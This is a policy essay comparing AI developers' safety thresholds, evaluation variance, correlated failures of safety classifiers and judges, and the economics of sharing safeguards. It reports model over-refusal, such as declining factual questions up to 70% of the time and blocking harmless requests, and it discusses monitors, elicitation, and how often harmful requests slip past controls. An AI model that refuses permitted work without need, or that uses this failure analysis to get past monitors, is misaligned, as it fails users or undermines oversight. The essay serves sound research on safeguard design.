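A model that could guide a science graduate through making a known agent but could not help release it might cross OpenAI's threshold, which concerns creating a threat, and stay below Anthropic's, which includes deployment. Whether it crossed Google's would depend on how much harm the company's own reference scenarios predict. Google's one "critical" level for these weapons also seems closer to OpenAI's "High" than to its "Critical", so comparing the labels would be misleading.

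The choice of baseline probably matters little at this level, because the tools of 2021 included little useful generative AI. It matters more for novel weapons, where Anthropic's baseline is what a team could do with the best AI models of 2023. A new model looks like a smaller advance when it is compared with a later baseline.

Firms also respond differently when they are unsure whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. It did so in August 2026 with a model called Astra, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks and was pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Google instead sets "alert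 thresholds" below its critical levels. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still distant and the risk is acceptable, Google may move the alert threshold. Two firms with identical test results could therefore take different steps.

Of the three firms, only Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks in its policy. METR listed cyber operations among the threats that the policy covered in 2025, but none of the four thresholds in the July 2026 version concerns them. Anthropic may still have safeguards against cyberattacks, since it describes the policy as only one part of its approach. But without a threshold, nobody can compare OpenAI's decision on Astra with an equivalent one under Anthropic's policy.

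None of the three firms specifies how much protection is enough once a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Google requires its reviewers to find the remaining risk "acceptable" and concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. OpenAI relies on a holistic judgement of the evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version of OpenAI's policy, approved of the general direction of its misuse safeguards but found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

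That judgement can also depend on competitors. Google considers whether other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, because its own release then adds little risk. Weak controls at one company can thus lower the standard another sets for itself. Anthropic may make the same argument, but if it plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to keep the company to its mission, must explicitly approve the decision. Otherwise the two executives decide and then inform them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such judgements.

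### One model, several scores

Even a common threshold would be of little use if the same model scored differently in different firms' tests. In 2023 Hugging Face investigated why its public ranking gave Meta's LLaMA 65B a much lower score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, than Meta had reported. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how three programs ran the exam on the same model. Two scored it at about 64%, and the third at 49%. Falcon 40B, a rival model, beat LLaMA under the third program but lost to it under the other two.

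The programs worded the questions slightly differently, but their scores differed mainly because they used different methods, all reasonable, to decide what the model had answered. One checked which of the four letters, A to D, the model gave the highest probability. Another counted an answer as right only if the correct letter was more probable than any other possible next piece of text. The program with the low score compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer.

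Tests of AI agents have more sources of variation, because an agent also needs a computer to work on. Anthropic reported in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) that changing the agent's computing resources shifted scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding test, by six percentage points. Some tasks crashed under tight limits for reasons unrelated to the model's skill, and generous limits also let the agent try approaches that needed more memory. Gaps between leading models on such tests are often smaller than six points.

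A shared evaluation framework such as Inspect removes some of this variation, but testers still choose which tools the model gets, how many attempts it has and how hard they work to bring out its abilities, which researchers call elicitation. Elicitation matters a great deal for safety thresholds because weak elicitation produces a low score, and a low score lets a firm skip the safeguards. OpenAI treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, and Google warns that other actors may put much more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do. In METR's comparison, however, only seven of the twelve policies included commitments on elicitation, and those of Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA did not.

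In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and the exercise showed that two careful firms can be far from a common measure. OpenAI ran its internal tests on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic ran its own on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each firm relaxed some of the outer safeguards on its models so the other could complete its tests, and both published their findings in August.

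Anthropic found that o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as or better than its own models, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to talk them out of their rules. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models declined less often and gave more wrong answers.

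That last result has no obvious winner. A hospital may prefer a model that declines to answer, while a user who checks every answer may prefer one that tries. The firms would have to agree on how much worse a wrong answer is than a refusal before they could combine the two rates into one score.

The design of the exercise also made the firms' controls hard to compare. Each firm chose its own tests, so the two reports had no common scale. Each also knew its own models far better than its rival's, which is why OpenAI warned against reading the results as a like-for-like comparison. Because the firms had relaxed some safeguards, the results showed how the models behaved but little about the classifiers and monitors around them. The exercise still worked well as a search for problems that the other firm had overlooked, which doesn't require a common scale as ranking the firms' controls would.

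### Do firms need to differ?

One serious argument for developers keeping different controls is that safeguards should suit each developer's models and circumstances. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a company that releases its model's weights for anyone to download may need different safeguards from one that runs the model on its own servers. A model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably may need fewer limits on who can use it. Developers also face different attackers and have different resources.

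Differences in customers and products are a good reason for firms to use different components and settings, but they do little to justify different definitions. Anthropic's customers and Google's products have no bearing on which baseline year is better or whether a science graduate counts as a novice. The best case for different thresholds concerns open weights. A developer cannot take them back once people have downloaded them, so it has reason to act at a lower level of danger. But it could do that on a common scale, by committing to act at level two where others act at level three.

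The other argument is that nobody knows the best methods yet, and an early standard could lock in poor ones. Recent history supports it. According to Anthropic's page on its policy's history, the company issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the May version revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The original policy tied each capability level to a set of required protections. The current one calls for arguments instead, because Anthropic found it could not specify in advance which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would then be enough. OpenAI concluded in August 2026 that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. If governments had made the 2023 policies compulsory for everyone, they would now be enforcing rules that the companies that wrote them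 have replaced or are rewriting.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the companies' varied early frameworks also served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. But SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, both quoted by METR, adopt the frameworks' topics without setting any thresholds. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish how it defines and assesses its thresholds. The EU code asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. This avoids locking in a weak method but leaves in place the differences that prevent comparison between firms.

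Regulators or industry bodies could reduce those differences without prescribing methods by asking every developer to state whom its threshold concerns, which baseline it uses, and whether the threshold covers making a weapon, releasing it or both. For each test, the developer would also report the mix of harmful and harmless requests, the tools the model had and how much effort went into elicitation. Firms could still change these choices as they learned more, and readers could at least see why two figures differed.

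Converting one figure into another would also require some common tests. Early standardisation is riskier for these tests, because developers may tune their controls to a known test until a high score means little. Replacing the tests often would help, but someone would have to pay for writing new ones, and scores from different years would not be comparable.

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that flexible requirements have a drawback, since one developer's view of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It recommends that third parties judge whether developers' arguments are adequate. A common judge could make up for some differences in method, provided it applied the same standard of evidence to every firm.

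### Who pays for the differences

Part of the extra work caused by divergence falls on developers themselves, especially where laws and company policies define terms differently. OpenAI's framework for regulators covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Its internal policy may define catastrophic risk differently, so the company maintains both documents. Anthropic uses separate compliance documents to address legal definitions that differ from its own.

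A developer with stricter requirements also bears costs that its rivals can avoid. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring checks every token (a small piece of text) that its most capable models process in certain kinds of training and use, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed. A rival that requires less can use that computing power for training or cheaper service. Anthropic cites this kind of pressure as its reason for no longer promising to meet its full safety recommendations alone, arguing that developers with the weakest protections would otherwise set the pace.

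People outside the companies have to interpret safety reports themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who regularly writes long reviews of such reports, read the 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, which Google published in October 2026. It includes separate assessments against Google's critical and tracked levels for biological and similar weapons, as well as a section on external testing. In his review, *Gemini 4 Argon*, Mowshowitz complains that he often had no way to tell what the scores meant. He also found that Google compared the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that the new model always came out ahead. If an experienced reader struggles with one firm's report, a hospital choosing between three developers will probably struggle more.

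Auditors and regulators have more expertise, but they have to repeat the work for each developer. A reviewer who has learned Anthropic's thresholds has to start again with Google's. Anthropic plans to ask its external reviewers for public comments within 30 days, but admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. A regulator under a law like SB 53 can check whether a company follows its own published framework, but the framework provides no common standard for comparing companies. If outsiders can't tell which controls are better, developers get less credit for strong controls and have less reason to improve weak ones.

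The developers could remove most of these differences, but much of the burden falls on others, which helps explain why the differences persist. The companies now say they want common rules. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI argued in September 2026 that standards "can create shared definitions of high-quality evidence". News emerged the same month that OpenAI was planning a joint standards body with Google and Anthropic, though the body's enforcement powers were undecided, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.

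## Do separately built controls fail separately?

The main safety argument against sharing controls is that one flaw in a shared control exposes every firm that uses it, whereas a separately built control may catch what another misses. The protection gained by building controls separately depends on what happens when a single control fails and on whether the controls miss different cases.

### Two firms that each miss 5%

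Suppose two firms' classifiers each miss 5% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, 0.25% of harmful requests get past both classifiers (0.05 × 0.05) and 9.75% get past at least one (1 − 0.95²). If the firms share one classifier, both figures are 5%.

Suppose two firms each miss 5% of requests, whether they share a classifier or use separate ones that fail independently. Separate classifiers let fewer requests past both firms but more past at least one, and which matters more depends on the harm. Banks that all use one fraud detector could all lose money to the same scheme at once, and separate detectors make that less likely. But a person who wants help with a weapon needs only one model to answer. If that person can try both firms, separate classifiers raise the chance of success from 5% to 9.75%. With five firms the chance is 22.6%, even though all five would miss the same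 request only about three times in 10 million.

Differences in quality make this worse. If one firm misses 2% of harmful requests and the other 8%, a person who knows which firm is weaker can use only that firm and face the 8% miss rate. Sharing the better firm's threat information could lower that rate, even if the two firms' remaining misses became more alike.

Separate controls are more useful when one firm places them in sequence, so that a harmful request has to get past both. If each misses a share *p* of requests, the chance that both miss is

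*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses: 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the controls always miss the same requests. The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. With *p* at 5% and *ρ* at 0.3, the result is 0.25% + 1.43%, or about 1.7%. The second control still stops two-thirds of what the first lets through. A firm that assumed independence, however, would underestimate its risk nearly sevenfold.

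A second control with a higher miss rate can be the better addition if its failures are less correlated with the first's. If the first control misses 5% of requests, adding one that independently misses 10% brings the joint miss rate down to 0.5%, compared with 1.7% for one that misses 5% with a correlation of 0.3. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the same reasoning to methods for making AI systems safe. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in 10 billion cases if they were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated. They compared seven methods against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities, and tentatively concluded that many methods would fail under the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often any method fails.

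### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this question decades before AI developers did. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method would be very reliable if the versions failed independently. Airbus used a two-version form to control the A310's wing flaps.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same requirements for a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random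 inputs and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed. The shared failures involved programs from both universities.

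About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not after rounding. Others recognised only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working independently make mistakes in the same places.

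Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the finding. They objected that a small class assignment with few development rules did not represent the method, and that their own experiments at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had produced different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the UCLA study their critics relied on had tested independence. Meanwhile, a NASA-led team that included one of the critics had used programs from another experiment and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

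The critics were right that an experiment on one small program can't settle the matter, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves. Voting also worked better in their experiment than the dispute suggests. It cut failures by a factor of about 17, from an average of about 700 inputs per million for a single program to about 40 for three programs voting. Had the failures been independent, the students' individual failure counts imply that three programs voting would have failed on about one input per million, a reduction of several hundredfold.

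*An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, still described fault correlation between separately written versions of a program as debatable in 2005. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for systems that must almost never fail, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently.

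AI agents have since made it cheap enough to write separate versions and repeat the test. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the 1986 requirements to agents from five systems, running 23 models and writing in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original 200-case screening. On a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Failures still overlapped between programs from different companies and in different programming languages. Most of the faulty programs went wrong on the same two of the 15 launch conditions, where many agents calculated the wrong kind of circle around three points. Some other errors came from an ambiguity in the requirements, which separate programming could not have removed.

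Voting among three programs at a time cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48. The 95th percentile of failures barely fell, from 429 to 419. Voting protected well against mistakes unique to one program but poorly against mistakes that many programs shared.

### Models that make the same mistakes

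Many AI safeguards are themselves language models, so two firms that write their classifiers separately may still build on similar models. Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. In a second set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

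Researchers have studied this most closely in "judges", language models that grade or classify other text, much as a safety classifier does. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine judges from seven model families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, where independence predicted fewer than one. Kohli converted the overlap into a number of independent votes with the formula

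*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *ρ* the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges could never raise that above 1/*ρ*, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Some of the questions divide human readers too, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

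Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 pairs. Each model was right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. A wider comparison of six leading models found that models from different companies were about as correlated as Google's Gemini models were with each other.

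Mixing strong and weak models helped more than mixing companies. The correlation between a leading model and a smaller, openly available one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. The small models were wrong about a third of the time, however, so adding them did not always improve decisions. Compared with a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the mixed panel was less accurate on the general pairs (91.5% against 93.3%) but more accurate on the safety pairs (71.3% against 68.0%).

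Using models from different developers can make errors less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 model judges checked labels for online shopping data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within the same model family and 0.34 between different families. The panel did outperform its best member. The table applies these correlations to two controls in sequence that each miss 5% of harmful requests.

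| Source of the correlation | *ρ* | Both controls miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent controls | 0 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| A leading model and a small open one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Judges from different families (*SynthAVE*) | 0.34 | 1.9% | 8.1% |
| Judges from the same family (*SynthAVE*) | 0.53 | 2.8% | 7.2% |
| Three leading models on safety pairs (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.60 | 3.1% | 6.9% |
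| One shared control | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The row for a small open model is too optimistic, because no small model in the study came close to a 5% error rate. The other rows suggest that a second control from a different developer is worth having, but that the two together let through several times as many requests as they would if they failed independently.

None of these studies compared rival companies' safety classifiers on harmful requests, so the correlation between those classifiers could be higher or lower than the studies found. Classifiers that firms train on different rules may overlap less than general-purpose judges. But overlap seems to grow in unusual cases, and people who misuse AI models are more likely than ordinary users to send unusual requests. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*,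 had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and found that failures coincided more on inputs at the limits of what a problem allowed. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and only 24% when one model had written all five.

Models also tend to make the same mistakes in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the fifteen models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If the same holds for judging harmful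 requests, a human reviewer adds more independent protection than another model, though reviewers are slow and can check only a small share of traffic.

### Heartbleed and the upkeep of shared software

A well-known failure of a widely shared safeguard occurred in OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts internet traffic. On 7 April 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the library that could leak private data from servers around the world. Firms that had separately chosen OpenSSL were all exposed at once.

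OpenSSL had very little money for a component so many companies depended on. Its foundation received about $2,000 a year in donations and had never taken in more than $1 million in a year from all sources, as Krawczyk reported for Digital Trends. One person worked on it full-time and a handful part-time. The foundation's president, Steve Marquess, said it needed half a dozen full-time staff, according to ITPro's *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed*. About a week after Heartbleed was disclosed, new donations had reached $9,000, mostly from individuals. eWeek's *Linux Foundation's CII Funds Efforts to Prevent the Next Heartbleed* (2014) lists the lack of resources as only one of many possible reasons for the flaw, and nobody can show that more staff would have caught it.

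After the failure, large companies did pay to support neglected open-source projects, through the Core Infrastructure Initiative that the Linux Foundation announced on 24 April 2014. The initiative paid for two people to work on OpenSSL full-time for three years and for a security audit. The money also allowed the OpenSSL team to hold its first meeting in 15 years, according to the Linux Foundation's *Answering the Call for Werner Kochs Everywhere*.

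OpenSSL (2023) describes this funding as a short-term measure. Sponsorship varied too much from year to year to support hiring, and payments for particular features weren't a reliable source of income either. Since 2020 the project has relied mainly on support contracts. By August 2023 it had just over 70, which paid for eight full-time consultants. It therefore took about nine years to pass the staffing level Marquess had asked for. Companies bought the contracts for their own benefit, such as repairs to old versions or the right to put their own name on OpenSSL's certificate for a US government cryptography standard. Inspect Evals, which also struggled to get its users to pay, might find similar customers for support or for test evidence that a firm can show its own clients.

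One repair to a shared component serves every user, but after Heartbleed each company had to install the repair, replace its security certificates and ask its users to change their passwords. Some were still doing so three weeks later, according to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking?*. A supplier that runs a safeguard for everybody avoids this delay by updating it centrally, but a faulty update would reach everybody just as fast.

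Whether a shared control's faster repair outweighs its wider exposure depends on how many firms look for flaws. Suppose five firms have separate controls with one serious flaw each, and each firm has a 10% chance per month of finding its own. Each flaw then lasts ten months on average, for a total of 50 firm-months of exposure. If the five firms instead share one control with one flaw and all look for it, their combined chance of finding it is 41% per month. The flaw then lasts about 2.4 months on average, for a total of 12 firm-months. But if only one firm looks, the total is 50 firm-months again, and all five firms are exposed at the same time.

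### Common requirements, separate software

Firms could share a control's requirements and tests but write the software separately. Ethereum, a public blockchain (a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep in agreement), has worked this way for years. Several teams write their own versions of the software, called clients, from a common specification. Operators who run these clients vote on each new batch of transactions, and the record becomes final when two-thirds of the votes agree.

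On 4 December 2025 this arrangement worked as intended. A flaw overloaded nearly every computer running one client, Prysm, and voting participation fell to 75%. According to Prysm's *Mainnet postmortems*, the network missed 18.5% of its blocks over about four and a half hours, and operators lost about 382 units of Ethereum's currency in rewards, but ordinary users barely noticed. A faulty client with more than a third of the network would have stopped transactions from becoming final, and one with more than two-thirds could have made an invalid record final. Diversity also has to be maintained, since another client, Lighthouse, may have held more than 56% of the network after the incident.

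Separate software gave less protection in May 2023, when two Ethereum clients, Prysm and Teku, had the same weakness. Different teams had written them, but had made a similar design choice. Participation fell as low as about 31%, and the network twice briefly stopped finalising transactions. A third client, Lighthouse, handled the situation differently and kept running, which helped the network recover.

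Separately built software can also have the same wrong setting. In February 2025, three of the five teams building one type of Ethereum client had failed to set the correct deposit address for a test network, according to Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup*. As a result, all three clients accepted an invalid block, Seri-Levi writes in *The Pectra Holesky Incident*.

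Building software separately does not protect against an error in the requirements that every version follows. On 5 March 2025, an upgrade on another Ethereum test network produced many empty blocks because every client followed a specification that told it to reject a type of message the network's deposit system turned out to send (van der Wijden, 2025, *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*). The teams identified the cause within minutes and restored normal service in about six and a half hours (Beiko, 2025, *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*). Beiko adds that the main network's configuration ruled out the same failure there.

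Separate software also makes some errors easier to find. In February 2025, a participant in a security competition reported a discrepancy between two Ethereum clients, with three test cases. One client passed all three and the other passed only the first. Within about an hour and a quarter, the developers had confirmed that the second client departed from the specification (*BLS12-381 Pairing Consensus Issue*, 2025). With only one client, nobody would have had a second result to compare. Comparing versions can't reveal an error that they all share, which is why Knight and Leveson objected to treating agreement between programs as proof that they are correct.

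Common tests have a similar weakness. They help every firm remove the faults they cover but leave the rest in place. In their reply to the critics, Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind shared failures. They suggest that people who write tests may make the same mistakes as the people who write the programs. AI developers that adopt a common test set would therefore benefit from continuing to write their own tests and telling each other about the failures they find.

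Under this compromise, developers of biology classifiers would agree on the line between dangerous and routine requests, have many outside biologists check it, and then build different kinds of classifier to enforce it. The agreed line needs the most checking, because every classifier would miss a dangerous technique that the line left out. Choosing different kinds of classifier matters more than having different companies write them. Two text classifiers that rival companies train from similar language models probably miss many of the same requests, while a linear probe and a text classifier may well miss different ones.

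## Safety methods as a competitive advantage

The public may want rival firms to build different safeguards so that one flaw does not affect everyone. Firms also have a commercial reason to keep their safeguards separate, because a better safeguard may win customers and a firm that shares it loses that advantage. This commercial case rests on four claims: that customers pay for safety, that a firm invests more when rivals cannot copy the result, that safety methods are too entangled with the rest of a product to share, and that a firm that owns its controls is accountable for them and can change them quickly.

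### Do customers pay for safety?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks safety methods can give a company a competitive advantage. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down together, and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported parts of the plan. Zuckerberg disagreed in a post on X, writing that trust and alignment (whether an AI system does what its users intend) are becoming the capabilities that "will differentiate agents and models". He added that people would not want agents that depart from their instructions, and that companies face liability when their systems cause harm, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*.

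His example was Muse, Meta's AI agent, which books flights and answers email. A second agent, Sentinel, monitors Muse and can ask the user for approval when Muse seems about to exceed its authority. Meta delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, and did not ask its rivals to wait too. Muse launched on 8 September and within weeks became the most popular free app in both Apple's and Google's stores, according to JawaPos' *Usai Tolak Perlambatan AI, Zuckerberg Salip Michael Dell sebagai Orang Terkaya Keempat* (2026). So Meta did not lose its market by delaying. But people may have chosen Muse because it was free and useful, and download figures can't show whether Sentinel contributed.

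The claim that safety methods are a competitive advantage is most convincing where the customer is also the person at risk. Someone whose agent cancels the wrong subscription will notice and may switch. Someone who gets help with a weapon from a chatbot has no complaint, and the people in danger are not part of the transaction. Trout (2025), who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, similarly finds in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that market forces add to the pressure of liability when a product harms its own buyers, but provide too little discipline when a catastrophe harms others.

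Liability is also limited to what a company can pay. A firm worth $100 billion that might cause $1 trillion of damage has no financial reason to worry about the last $900 billion. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, and Trout counts this among the distortions that make firms take too little care.

Customers notice when a misuse classifier blocks harmless requests, but not when it lets dangerous ones through. Biologists, for example, can tell when Claude Fable 5's classifier blocks an ordinary question and when an update makes it less strict. The market therefore rewards a developer for blocking fewer harmless requests, but gives it little reward for catching more harmful ones unless an outsider measures and publishes the catch rate.

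### Entangled methods and accountable owners

Developers often can't separate a safety method from the rest of the product. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this "safety-capability entanglement" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*: work on some safety measures also advances what a model can do, and some measures require an advanced model. For example, training a model on answers that people prefer teaches it both to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. A firm that published its full training method would therefore also show rivals how it improves its product.

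Even a small component, such as a linear probe, can reveal details of the model it was built for. A probe has one weight for each internal activation it reads, so anyone who sees it can count the weights and learn how wide the model is at that point, which many developers keep secret. A written list of dangerous laboratory techniques reveals no such details. Entanglement is therefore a reason to withhold training methods and probes, but a poor reason to withhold threat lists, rules or test questions.

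Meta's public position emphasizes responsibility more than secrecy. Zuckerberg said in an interview that the industry did not need to coordinate and that "each lab needs to take the time" when it sees problems (Yildirim, *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety*, 2026). He also said that every lab has both "the responsibility and incentive" to train its models safely (Associated Press, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, similarly calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). He has also said that AI companies should "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, 2026).

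If a shared classifier misses a harmful request, the developer that deployed it, the group that maintains it and the committee that wrote its rules can each blame the others. A firm that built everything itself has no one else to blame. But contracts and law determine who is responsible for a failure, regardless of who wrote the code, so a firm can use a shared component and still accept responsibility for the whole system, as a car maker does when it buys brakes from a supplier.

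Firm-specific controls are not always faster to change than shared ones. Anthropic could rewrite its biology rules within weeks because it didn't need other firms' consent, and a committee of five rivals would probably have taken longer. But Apollo Research got new features from the maintainers of the shared Inspect framework faster than it had feared. A shared tool with a few full-time maintainers can change faster than a private one that nobody has time to maintain.

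Meta's position is also narrower than the headlines suggest. It rejects a joint decision on pace and any body that would take charge of safety for all the firms. But Zuckerberg supports independent evaluators and wants a "larger and more diverse ecosystem" of them. On 29 September, two weeks after his post, Meta and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes the signatories' promises of internal controls, outside auditors and regular meetings to set safety standards. Meta has also released its Llama Guard classifier for anyone to use.

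### When rivals invest more by cooperating

The remaining claim, that firms invest more when rivals cannot copy them, has a long history in economics. The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do, which lowers its cost of production, and then how much to sell. A share *β* of each firm's research benefit, the spillover, reaches its rival without payment. If *xᵢ* is a firm's own research and *xⱼ* its rival's, the cost of making one unit is

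*A* − *xᵢ* − *βxⱼ*

and research costs *γxᵢ*²/2, so each further step costs more than the last. The market price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total quantity on sale.

If the firms compete in both stages, each does this much research:

*x** = (*a* − *A*)(2 − *β*) / (4.5*bγ* − (2 − *β*)(1 + *β*))

If they choose their research together to maximise their joint profit, but still compete for sales, each does

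*x̂* = (*a* − *A*)(1 + *β*) / (4.5*bγ* − (1 + *β*)²)

The second amount is larger whenever 1 + *β* exceeds 2 − *β*, that is, when more than half the benefit spills over.

The threshold is one half because, in this kind of market, a firm's sales respond twice as strongly to its own cost as to its rival's. When firm 1 does one more unit of research, its own cost falls by 1, which takes sales from firm 2, and firm 2's cost falls by *β*, which helps it win sales back. The net effect on firm 2 is therefore proportional to 2*β* − 1, so firm 1's research hurts firm 2 when *β* is below one half and helps it when *β* is above. Unlike firms acting alone, firms that decide together take this effect into account, so they do less research in the first case and more in the second.

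The table shows both cases for *a* − *A* = 10, *b* = 1 and *γ* = 4. The last two columns give the total fall in each firm's unit cost from its own and its rival's research.

| Spillover *β* | Research per firm, competing | Research per firm, cooperating | Benefit per firm, competing | Benefit per firm, cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.25 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.72 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
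| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 2.86 |

The first column of results supports the case for keeping methods private, because competing firms do twice as much research when nothing leaks as when everything does. The benefit columns support it much less. Firms that share everything without agreeing on how much each will spend do half as much research, but each also gets all of its rival's work, so both benefit as much as they would under complete secrecy. This assumes that the two firms' research doesn't overlap. If both would have discovered the same thing, a free rider gains less.

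The half-way rule also holds *β* fixed, but a joint laboratory changes *β* as well as how much firms spend. Two firms that share all results and agree on their budgets each do 1.43 units of research, more than the 1.25 that each does in complete secrecy, and this ordering does not depend on the numbers in the example. Rivals may therefore be right to coordinate their budgets if they also share their findings, even when it would be a mistake to do so while keeping their findings secret.

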